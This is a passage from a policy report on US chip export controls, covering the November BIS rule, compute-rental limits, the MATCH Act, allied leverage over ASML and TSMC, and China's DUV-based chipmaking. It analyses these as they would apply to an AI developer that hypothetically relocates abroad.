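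The rule also limits the other ways of rebutting the presumption. According to National Law Review, two of them are no longer available if the designer or its ultimate parent is in certain groups of countries or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which are newly restricted. This mainly affects smaller advanced chips, such as those for networking, because accelerators would have failed the transistor count anyway. Israel is in one of the affected groups (D:4), and its designers cannot be authorized either, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

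This gives Washington a quieter option than the Entity List for a relocating developer with its own chip. BIS could decline to approve the developer as a designer, and TSMC would then need a licence for every shipment. BIS would not have to find that the developer threatened national security, or write to TSMC. TSMC would be refusing an order that its own compliance department had already flagged, which is easier than dropping an established customer. A developer planning to leave would benefit from getting approved first, because BIS would then have to take it off the list of approved designers, and the developer would probably argue that this was punishment for moving.

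The rule's origin suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might not make such decisions itself. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually announce this about their own regulations, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign that departments disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

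### Which buyers need a licence

Whether a finished accelerator needs a licence depends first on where it is going. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a licence is required for three groups of countries that BIS regards as risky or hostile (D:1, D:4 and D:5), except for allies and partners that also belong to group A:5 or A:6, such as Israel. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* lists the countries that the 2023 version of this requirement added, from Armenia to Yemen. They included the UAE but not the United Kingdom, Israel or Singapore. The November rule then added Singapore and the other four countries.

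BIS can approve exports that require a licence, and its starting presumption depends on the destination. It presumes it will refuse applications for China and the other embargoed countries, except for some weaker chips, and approve those for the UAE and places such as Kazakhstan. Applications for the five new countries get no presumption either way, and BIS considers how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS investigators. On paper, an application to send Rubins to Kazakhstan therefore starts from a better position than one for Singapore.

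Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS moved the UAE into country group A:5 on 10 July 2026, citing its status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its promises to protect American technology. This made most exports easier, but BIS set up a separate system for accelerators, under which it approves companies individually. A deal needs no licence if every company in it has that approval. A developer moving to Abu Dhabi would have to get approved or buy under a licence, and the US government would decide in both cases.

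The exception for US-headquartered buyers in the five new countries requires the supplier to file monthly reports that list what it shipped, including product codes and quantities, and name the ultimate parent of each party. A developer would lose the exception if it moved its headquarters out of the United States, whatever the destination. If its new headquarters were in London and it had a data centre in Malaysia, the next delivery to Malaysia would need a licence, even though a delivery to London would not.

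The rule took effect the day it was published, and only shipments already on their way could continue under the old terms, for 30 days. By contrast, TSMC had four months in 2020 to finish chips for Huawei. A developer counting on a similar grace period to stockpile chips might not get one.

### Renting, and the 12-million limit

A company that can't buy accelerators can rent time on someone else's. The November rule requires a licence to supply accelerators to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides more than 12 million units of compute, measured in total processing performance (TPP), to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries.

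TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do at its theoretical best. It equals the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers involved. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from looking more powerful just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. For a group of chips, BIS adds up their TPPs.

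The table's figures for older chips come from National Law Review. Those for Rubin are derived from Nvidia's published speeds of 35,000 trillion four-bit operations a second for training and 50,000 trillion for running models.

| Accelerator | Approximate TPP | GPUs needed to pass 12 million | Racks of 72 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Usually sold in servers of eight, so 95 servers |
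| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 5 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 4 |
| Rubin | 140,000 (training figure) or 200,000 (running figure) | 86 or 61 | 2 or 1 |

The limit is low, at less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence. The one-gigawatt data centre with 400,000 Rubins would have a TPP of at least 56 billion, so the rule would apply if it rented about 0.02% of its capacity to Chinese companies. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network.

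A developer in London or Singapore is not from an embargoed country, so it can rent unlimited compute under this rule. But Holland & Knight point out that BIS also counts compute rented to a company elsewhere towards the limit if that company trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A cloud company renting to a developer with large Chinese clients would therefore need to know about them. If it could not or would not tell Nvidia, BIS would presume that Nvidia knew the data centre was over the limit.

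The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. It would not stop a relocated developer from continuing to rent chips in Virginia from an American cloud company, though the developer would then be running its models in the country it had left.

### Whether BIS can regulate renting at all

BIS regulates how the chips are used to try to avoid the objection that computing services fall outside the EAR. Under the EAR, a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country can count as a "transfer", which may need a licence. According to BIS, a data centre makes such a transfer when it starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, even if the chips never leave the building.

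This is a decent argument for chips delivered after the rule took effect. BIS has long based licence requirements on what the buyer will do with an item, and the seller can warn the buyer at the time of sale. The argument is harder to defend for data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule never identifies the prohibition the licence would lift.

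Since 2023, BIS rules have required a licence for accelerators "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says that this always included a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it invites companies that read the rules differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such assertions "significant but contestable". According to Mondaq, BIS's own guidance of May 2025 described renting accelerators to train models for Chinese companies as a red flag for some other possible violation involving weapons or military intelligence, which suggests that BIS did not then consider the renting itself illegal.

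The dispute matters to a relocating developer because BIS could reuse the reasoning. Suppliers need a licence when a company on the Entity List is the "end user" of an item. If a company that rents more than half of a data centre is the end user of its chips, Nvidia might need a licence to supply any data centre where a listed developer was the main tenant. The November rule does not go that far, and the developer could spread its work over several providers so that it never rented more than half of any one. But few providers outside the largest cloud companies could easily withstand losing a tenant of that size, and most of the largest are American.

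The rule also lets BIS impose the data-centre requirement by letter. National Law Review ties this power to the risk that chips will end up serving companies from embargoed countries. BIS could write to Nvidia about a data centre used by a developer in London, but it would need some reason to think that Chinese companies would benefit. The letter to Anthropic suggests that officials may find it easy to give such a reason.

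### London, Tel Aviv, Abu Dhabi or Singapore

If the developer has moved both its headquarters and its parent company, has no Chinese owners or customers, and is not yet subject to any order, its position would depend a good deal on the city it chose.

| New headquarters | Having its own accelerator made | Buying accelerators for use there | Renting compute there | What it loses by leaving the US |
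|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Possible without a licence if approved, or if authorized while its application is recent | No licence | From any provider | The US exception in the five countries |
| Israel | Possible without a licence only if BIS approves it individually | No licence | From any provider | The US exception, the chance to be authorized, and two ways of clearing its smaller chips |
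| UAE | Apparently as in the UK, but less certain | Licence, with approval presumed, unless every party is on BIS's approved list | From a provider that BIS has approved or licensed | The US exception in the five countries |
| Singapore | Possible without a licence only if BIS approves it individually | Licence, decided case by case | Most easily from a US-headquartered provider | The US exception, now including at home, and the same routes as in Israel |

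London and Paris are the best choices under these rules. In London, the developer could buy Nvidia's Rubin chips like any other British company, and it could have chips of its own design made for as long as BIS kept its application open. Tel Aviv is nearly as good for a developer that plans to keep buying from Nvidia, but much worse for one that wants to stop using Nvidia's chips.

The entry for the UAE is uncertain. The country's recent addition to group A:5 appears to make its designers eligible for authorization, but BIS has kept accelerators for the UAE under separate control. TSMC might therefore be able to make a chip for a company in Abu Dhabi without a licence but need one to deliver it there. The company could put the chips in another country, but this would make sense only if it was in Abu Dhabi for something other than the electricity.

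Singapore is the worst of the four, even though it is a close American partner with no arms embargo against it. American cloud companies can still bring accelerators into Singapore under their own exception and rent them out, so a developer there would probably have to rent from an American company. BIS might object even to that if the developer used nearly all of a site, arguing that the developer, not the American company, was the real end user.

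A developer that moved its management abroad but remained a Delaware corporation would stay off the Entity List because it would still be an American company. But the exception in the five countries depends on where a company has its headquarters, so incorporation in the United States may not be enough to keep it. A Delaware company run from Singapore could still need a licence for each delivery of chips. It would do better to keep a real headquarters in the United States and build abroad through subsidiaries, as American developers already do.

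The developer's host government could also face penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and lists import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system among the possible consequences. Here too BIS has China in mind, but if a government helped an American developer get around a refusal, perhaps by letting a local company order the chips, officials in Washington would probably still cite the passage against it.

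## ASML and the governments whose consent Washington needs

SMIC's advanced production lines kept running without American service partly because Dutch and Japanese toolmakers went on helping. The United States has been trying since 2018 to get the Netherlands and Japan to match its restrictions on China. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would override both governments if they refused. This record concerns China, but it is the best available evidence of how allies would respond if Washington wanted their help against a relocating developer, or if one of them hosted the developer.

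### What the allies supply

ASML can get the mirrors for its EUV machines only from Zeiss and the drive laser only from Trumpf, both German companies. Japan's contribution to chipmaking is spread over more companies. Tokyo Electron sells nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive resist before EUV exposure and develop it afterwards. Lasertec is the only established seller of machines that use EUV light to inspect masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Japanese chemical companies make most of the world's resist, and Shin-Etsu and Sumco, both Japanese, make about half of the world's silicon wafers.

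Only Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, makes the EUV light source, so either the Dutch or the American government could stop the production of EUV machines. Washington has less control over DUV machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* names a Japanese company, Gigaphoton, as another supplier of their lasers, and Nikon sells complete DUV machines that compete with ASML's.

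### From one EUV sale to a rule about single chips

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials wanted to block the sale but had no legal means. Reuters reported in January 2020 that they had checked the machine's American content and found it below the 25% that would have brought it under the EAR. They lobbied the Dutch instead, and raised the matter when the prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House in July 2019. The licence had lapsed by then, and the Dutch did not renew it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes this as a last-minute block under heavy American pressure. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

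Chinese fabs turned to DUV machines, the best of which are immersion models that put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. SMIC can use these to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times. The United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, then spent months asking the Dutch and Japanese to do the same. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them in September for ASML's newer immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and above. Neither country named China in its rules.

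China's fabs had plenty of warning and stocked up on machines, much as Huawei had done with chips. Chinese customers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The same article cites an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

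Washington also began to rely less on persuasion. In October 2023 BIS removed the 25% minimum for controlled American content in certain immersion machines going to advanced Chinese fabs, so that any such content was enough to require a US licence. This covered two older ASML models that the Dutch rules had left out. The change did not apply if the exporting country had its own controls on the machine, and in September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models, which left ASML's customers in China no better off.

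BIS used the same approach on a much larger scale in December 2024. It claimed control over many kinds of foreign chip-making tools going to China, or to Chinese companies marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List, if the tool contained even one American chip. A chip made elsewhere with American technology or equipment could also trigger the rule. Every modern chip-making tool contains chips in its control electronics, and nearly all chips come from fabs with some American machines, so the rule could cover almost any tool in the listed categories.

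BIS then exempted tools exported from 33 countries that it considered to have adequate controls of their own, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list. The exemption covered the two countries whose toolmakers mattered most, Japan and the Netherlands, but BIS had still signaled to them that it believed it had the legal power to control their exports and was choosing not to use it.

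### The MATCH Act

The exemption left one large gap, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service tools in advanced Chinese fabs. To close it, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026. A House committee rewrote the bill and approved it on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50. The table compares the original bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with the text the committee took up, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

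| | As introduced | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Tools barred from the whole of China | All immersion DUV machines; tools for very cold (cryogenic) etching, cobalt deposition and the vertical wiring used in stacked memory; tools that already need a licence | Immersion DUV machines; tools in two existing control categories; tools that already face a presumption of denial |
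| Chinese factories covered | Advanced fabs; every factory of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong; Chinese toolmakers; partners of all these | Advanced fabs; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC factories already under US restrictions; Chinese toolmakers |
| Servicing tools in those factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, with no set policy of refusal |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

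YMTC and CXMT make memory chips, and Hua Hong is a foundry for older kinds of chips. Both versions of the bill spare existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) attributes the cuts to objections from allies and US technology companies.

In the committee's version, American officials would have 90 days to list the tools and factories concerned, and would start negotiating at once with every allied country that makes such tools. By day 240 they would have to tell Congress whether all those countries had adopted controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones, and name any that had not. The Commerce Department would then have to extend US controls to tools from the countries named. An ally could regain control of its licensing by adopting matching controls.

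The bill gives Commerce several ways to do this. It can claim jurisdiction over the finished machine under the foreign direct product rule or because the machine has any American content. It can also restrict what a foreign toolmaker does with American parts already under the EAR, and the bill names DUV light sources and lasers among the parts to consider. That method would be easier to enforce against ASML, because Cymer is in California and the government could stop its shipments. BIS would also have to send the heads of foreign toolmakers such as ASML licence letters setting out their obligations and the penalties, the same instrument it used on TSMC in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026.

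For the five years before it expires, the law would take away much of a president's freedom to relax America's chip controls in a trade deal. After the bargains of 2025, that may be part of its attraction for Congress. ChinaTalk suggests that the law would make the controls "almost immutable", but that goes too far given the expiry.

By early December 2026 the bill was well on its way into the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, although Congress had not yet passed it. In July *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a newsletter on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the Senate's defence bill would include it. The next day Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the bill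 gained support in November, when a scandal at Nvidia turned both parties towards stricter export controls. The last committee chairman whose approval was needed then gave it, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland).

Congressional leaders had not released the final text when Eastland wrote. People familiar with it told her that the changes were minimal and that foreign toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines but not face an outright ban. The Senate's original bill had kept the policy of refusal, so the final text seems to follow the House committee's version on that point. The Hindustan Times article reports that allies will have eight months, which also matches the committee's version. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but the White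 House could still ask for changes.

### What each side says

The sponsors argue that the United States has handicapped its own companies without keeping the tools out of China. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says American toolmakers face tougher rules than Dutch and Japanese ones, while Beijing evades controls on particular companies through front companies. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) points to the hundreds of immersion machines China imported from the Netherlands and their constant need for Dutch servicing. Both groups are campaigning for the bill, but the basic complaint about servicing is accurate. According to ChinaTalk, servicing tools in China brings in up to a quarter of some allied companies' revenue.

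The claim of unfair competition is weaker on sales. Applied Materials earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, according to the Hindustan Times article, so American toolmakers have hardly been shut out. The bill would also restrict some of their remaining trade. The stronger argument is that SMIC uses immersion machines to make AI processors for Huawei, and no Chinese company yet sells a proven one in volume.

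The Dutch government objects first to being overruled. It holds that each country is responsible for its own national security and so for its own export controls. "Extraterritorial measures run counter to this principle and are unacceptable between partners," a foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico, in a statement that Freedom Bunker reprinted. "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November, according to a Reuters report quoted by Zhang in the Epoch Times.

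The Dutch do not oppose export controls in principle. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament in June that his government shared its partners' security concerns but preferred to judge each licence application individually, Zhang reports. The Dutch also have a fair complaint that Washington was inconsistent, because it pressed them to give up Chinese sales while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker quoted by Freedom Bunker, said this made no sense. The complaint is somewhat weaker now that Nvidia has stopped those sales and one of the bills accompanying the MATCH Act would restrict its exports further.

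ASML has a lot of money at stake, though less than it had two years ago. China accounted for 29.1% of its net sales in 2025, according to Zhang. Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* gives 33%, probably because it leaves out servicing. The share fell to 19% in the first nine months of 2026, and ASML expects about 20% for the year. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, assuming ASML loses all its Chinese business. The $1 billion to $1.5 billion usually quoted covers only servicing, and a licence requirement might let some servicing continue.

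ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also argues that a ban would make China develop competing machines faster. Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing will try to push ASML out of the market whatever the Dutch do. Both could be right, since China was already trying to replace foreign tools before the bill, but a Chinese fab that can still buy a good Dutch machine has little reason to risk its production on an untested local one. The bill's servicing provisions might also achieve less than its sponsors hope. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could go to work for Chinese companies if their employers left.

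Beijing could punish companies that comply with American restrictions. According to Zhang, China issued regulations in April 2026 that let officials freeze assets, restrict trade and fine foreign companies for carrying out foreign laws that it considers improperly extraterritorial. ASML might then have to break either American or Chinese rules. TSMC faced a milder version of this problem after it dropped Huawei, and it followed the American rules.

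### Why threats are stronger together

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), trace this kind of power to global networks, which tend to form around a few hubs because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. BIS does both with chips by requiring foundries and sellers to report on their customers and to turn some of them away.

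Farrell and Newman wrote mainly about the internet and finance, but one of their cases is close to ASML's. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks. In 2018 the United States restored sanctions on Iran over European objections, and the EU updated its blocking statute to forbid European companies to comply with them. That November SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway, as Washington wanted. It said it was protecting the stability of the financial system, but it had also faced the threat of US sanctions.

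Farrell and Newman explain why hubs give states power but not how much a state can demand. The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger address that in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* and *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Their full model covers whole economies, but the central result fits on one line. Let N be all of a company's suppliers, H the suppliers that a powerful government can direct, and V the value of the company's business with a given set of suppliers. The company will accept a demand that costs it an amount c as long as

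c ≤ V(N) − V(N without H).

The government can demand anything that would cost the company less than losing all the controlled suppliers at once. If it could direct only one supplier, it could demand no more than the loss of that supplier would cost. Combining the threats therefore never weakens them, and it greatly strengthens them when the suppliers are substitutes for one another. Suppose a fab is worth 100, and would be worth 90 without Applied Materials because it could buy from Tokyo Electron, and 90 without Tokyo Electron for the same reason. With neither supplier, it would be worth 20. Threatening to cut off one supplier then supports a demand of up to 10, while threatening to cut off both supports a demand of up to 80, even though the two losses taken separately add up to only 20.

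These numbers are invented, but they fit SMIC's experience and the logic of the MATCH Act, which would put the Dutch and Japanese suppliers into H. Combining threats adds less where a supplier has no substitute. A fab that loses ASML can't print the finest layers however many American etchers it has, so adding an American threat to a Dutch one would hardly increase what the fab loses by defying them.

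The same formula explains why targets diversify. The economists' estimates use a standard demand model in which losing the controlled suppliers of an input multiplies the input's effective price by (1 − ω)^(−1/(σ − 1)), where ω is the share of the buyer's spending that goes to those suppliers and σ measures how easily the buyer can switch between suppliers. With σ set at 5 for illustration, losing suppliers with half the market raises the effective price by 19%. The increase is 78% at 90% of the market and 216% at 99%. Power rises steeply as control nears 100%, so a target can escape much of it by developing a fairly small alternative.

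The broker Bernstein, cited in the Hindustan Times article, estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. For all foreign toolmakers acting together, the same calculation gives a price increase of at least 78% in 2021 and at most 41% now. But tools for different steps can't replace each other, and nearly all the immersion machines are still foreign, so the market-wide average makes China look safer than it is.

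Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that each country can gain by reducing its dependence on others, but that when many do so without coordinating, they lose more of the benefits of trade than necessary. ASML makes a commercial version of this argument when it warns about Chinese rivals. Companies in allied countries have a similar incentive. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that expects Washington to keep extending its rules has a reason to design its machines without American parts, though replacing American EUV light sources would take many years, if it is possible at all.

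### If the target is a company in an allied country

If the model is right, Washington would need much less allied help against a relocating developer than against China. The MATCH Act could cost ASML as much as a fifth of its revenue. Cutting off a developer would cost ASML nothing, because TSMC would use the same machines to make chips for other customers, and it would cost TSMC very little. When c is that small, the threat of losing American supplies is enough by itself. The Dutch and Japanese governments would matter only if TSMC refused and Washington had to carry out the threat.

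At that point Washington would have a weaker legal basis for restricting ASML's sales than it has for sales to China. The December 2024 rules and the MATCH Act cover tools going to China and a few other countries, but not Taiwan. BIS could still stop Cymer from supplying light sources for machines bound for TSMC. It could also put TSMC on the Entity List with a footnote extending US export controls to foreign-made tools. The Dutch objected to American control over sales to a rival power. They would object much more to an embargo on ASML's largest customer, imposed to punish a company for moving to Europe.

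Allied governments have also usually agreed with Washington that China should not have the best chips, though they have argued about how far the restrictions should go and who should decide. They would have no such reason to act against a developer in Paris or London. Washington would have to convince them that the developer was a danger, offer them something in return, or rely on companies' fear of American penalties. Relying on that fear has worked best in the past, since SWIFT gave way while European governments were still protesting.

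The host and its partners would have several possible replies, and most would hurt them as well.

**The Netherlands** could restrict exports of EUV machines to the United States, where Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona fabs need them. This is the strongest reply any ally has, because only ASML sells the machines. But Washington could respond by cutting off ASML's supply of light sources, and then ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone. American chipmakers could keep using their existing machines for as long as the parts lasted, so the restriction would hurt future fabs more than current production.

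The Dutch have recently shown that they will give orders to a chip company. In September 2025 the government used an emergency law from 1952 to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. The United States had also been pressing for a change in the company's leadership, according to documents that a Dutch court released. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The episode suggests that the Netherlands also backs down quickly when a larger country can stop the supply of parts.

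**The European Union** has had an Anti-Coercion Instrument since December 2023. It allows the EU to respond with tariffs, limits on public contracts and restrictions on services and exports when a country uses trade measures to force a decision on the EU or a member state. Washington would probably say that it was acting against a private company, not forcing a government's decision. That argument would be weaker if American officials had asked France to send the developer home. Using the instrument requires an investigation, a vote by a qualified majority of member states and an attempt at negotiation. Together these steps could take most of a year, while a chip cutoff can take effect within days, as it did when TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

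**Japan** has used chip materials against a neighbour before. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it began requiring individual export licences for three chemicals that South Korea's chipmakers bought mainly from Japanese companies. It still approved many shipments, and South Korean chip production continued. Samsung and SK Hynix looked for other suppliers, and South Korea subsidised local ones. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, but its companies did not regain all the business they had lost. Japan could do far more harm to American fabs by withholding resist, but it relies on the United States for its defence and would have little reason to risk that for a foreign AI company.

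**Taiwan** is the only government that could order TSMC to keep supplying the developer. It showed some willingness to use chips as leverage in September 2025, when it announced restrictions on exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, though it suspended them within days. Taiwan seems very unlikely to use chips as leverage against the United States, which it relies on for weapons, and even less likely to do so for a company that had moved to France.

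Britain, one of the better hosts under the November rules, has less to withhold than any of these governments. Its best-known chip company, Arm, licenses processor designs that Nvidia and many others use, but Arm has a Japanese owner and its shares trade in New York. A British government would probably have to ask the Dutch or the EU for help, and they would be risking their own chip industry for a developer that had moved to Britain.

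## China's attempt to build a supply chain of its own

A host government that could not make Washington back down might try to do without American and allied technology. China has tried this harder than any other country. It has a large state budget, thousands of engineers and an enormous home market for chips, and it started well before the United States restricted its chipmakers. If it still cannot make competitive accelerators in quantity, a relocating developer's new host is unlikely to manage it in time to help.

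### Public money since 2002

In 2002 a state research programme backed a new company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), to build a Chinese DUV machine. SMEE fell well short, and the government renewed the effort in 2008. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for chips, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. It added about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Lithography is an explicit target of the 2024 phase, which is worth about $48 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The three phases total roughly $100 billion, less than TSMC would spend in two years at its 2026 rate.

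The fund is only part of the support. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, found that SMIC received $2.72 billion in government subsidies between 2018 and 2025, equal to 49% of its operating profit, according to UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元*. State funds also buy stakes in SMIC's new fabs, and minority shareholders put $1.92 billion into its subsidiaries in 2025. Tung represents a rival chipmaking economy, but the figures come from SMIC's own accounts.

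### What DUV light can print

Money has not solved China's main technical problem, which is that it cannot buy EUV machines. The smallest feature a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens or mirrors can gather, and a wider cone gives finer detail. The factor k1 describes how well the fab controls the rest of the process. Engineers can lower k1 with better masks and lighting, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a regular pattern of lines. The "feature" is the width of one line, which is half the pitch (the distance from one line to the next).

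| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest line at k1 = 0.25 | Smallest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 71.5 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 20.5 nm |
| Newest "high-NA" EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 12.3 nm |

These limits are theoretical, and real production stays somewhat above them. SMIC nevertheless makes chips with a pitch far below 71.5 nm. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, N+3, and measured a smallest metal pitch of 32.5 nm.

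SMIC makes lines finer than a single DUV exposure can print by patterning the same layer several times. In the simplest method, the fab divides the lines between two masks, prints and etches the first set, then coats the wafer again and prints the second set in the gaps. Another method prints the lines once, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls where each line stood. Repeating the process leaves four walls for each original line. Two interleaved DUV patterns could reach a pitch of 35.7 nm at best, which is not fine enough for N+3. An EUV machine could print the same lines in one exposure.

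Each extra pass takes time on the lithography machine and usually needs more coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. Each new pattern also has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. If every additional step spoiled 2% of the chips, 34 extra steps would halve the number that worked. An industry official quoted in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* thought the economics "simply don't work" against a competitor with EUV.

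### What a low yield costs

Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to the Hindustan Times. The effect on cost follows from a simple formula:

cost per good chip = wafer cost / (chips per wafer × yield).

Huawei's current accelerator, the Ascend 950, uses two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. About 143 dies of that size fit on a wafer. The wafer costs in the table are assumptions, and the higher one allows for the extra passes.

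| Case | Wafer cost | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual yield | $10,000 | 80% | 114 | $87 |
| Low yield | $10,000 | 40% | 57 | $175 |
| Low yield and a dearer wafer | $15,000 | 40% | 57 | $262 |

In the worst case the two dies cost $525, three times as much as in the best case. Huawei can easily afford that. It expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026 and planned to make about 750,000 of the 950PR, the first version of the 950, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That is up to $16,000 in revenue per chip. The loss of capacity is a more serious problem, because at half the yield China needs twice as many wafers, and twice as much time on scarce machines, to make the same number of accelerators.

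Yield also depends on the size of the die. If defects are spread evenly, the share of defect-free dies falls exponentially with area. A process that yields 40% on a 400-square-millimetre die would yield only about 22% on the 665-square-millimetre dies of Huawei's previous accelerator, the 910C. That roughly matches outside estimates. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* gives a CSIS figure of about 20% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process. Its *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that Morgan Stanley expected 30% by the end of 2025. None of these figures comes from SMIC or Huawei, which do not publish yields. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 to improve yield, since Huawei expected to rely more on SMIC and less on dies from TSMC.

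### How many advanced chips SMIC can make

SMIC reports its total production but not how much of it is advanced. In the third quarter of 2026 it used 97.3% of its capacity, which had reached 1.116 million wafers a month, according to World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*. SMIC counts in the older 200-millimetre size, so that capacity is equivalent to about half a million modern wafers a month. Tung notes that the great majority of the wafers are for chips at 28 nanometres or older.

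Estimates of China's capacity to make advanced chips differ by a factor of at least three. Early in 2026, Nikkei put the country's output of 7- and 5-nanometre-class chips at under 20,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Nikkei's sources spoke of reaching 100,000 within one to two years. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC alone in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called its forecast conservative. The estimates may differ partly because one counts installed machines and the other counts actual production. For comparison, TSMC's first Arizona fab, one of its smaller sites, makes an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month.

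SMIC's N+3 process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, STEEL Team and colleagues find. TSMC began volume production on N6 in 2020 and now makes 2-nanometre chips. SMIC's process has improved but may be close to its limit. David Dai of Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

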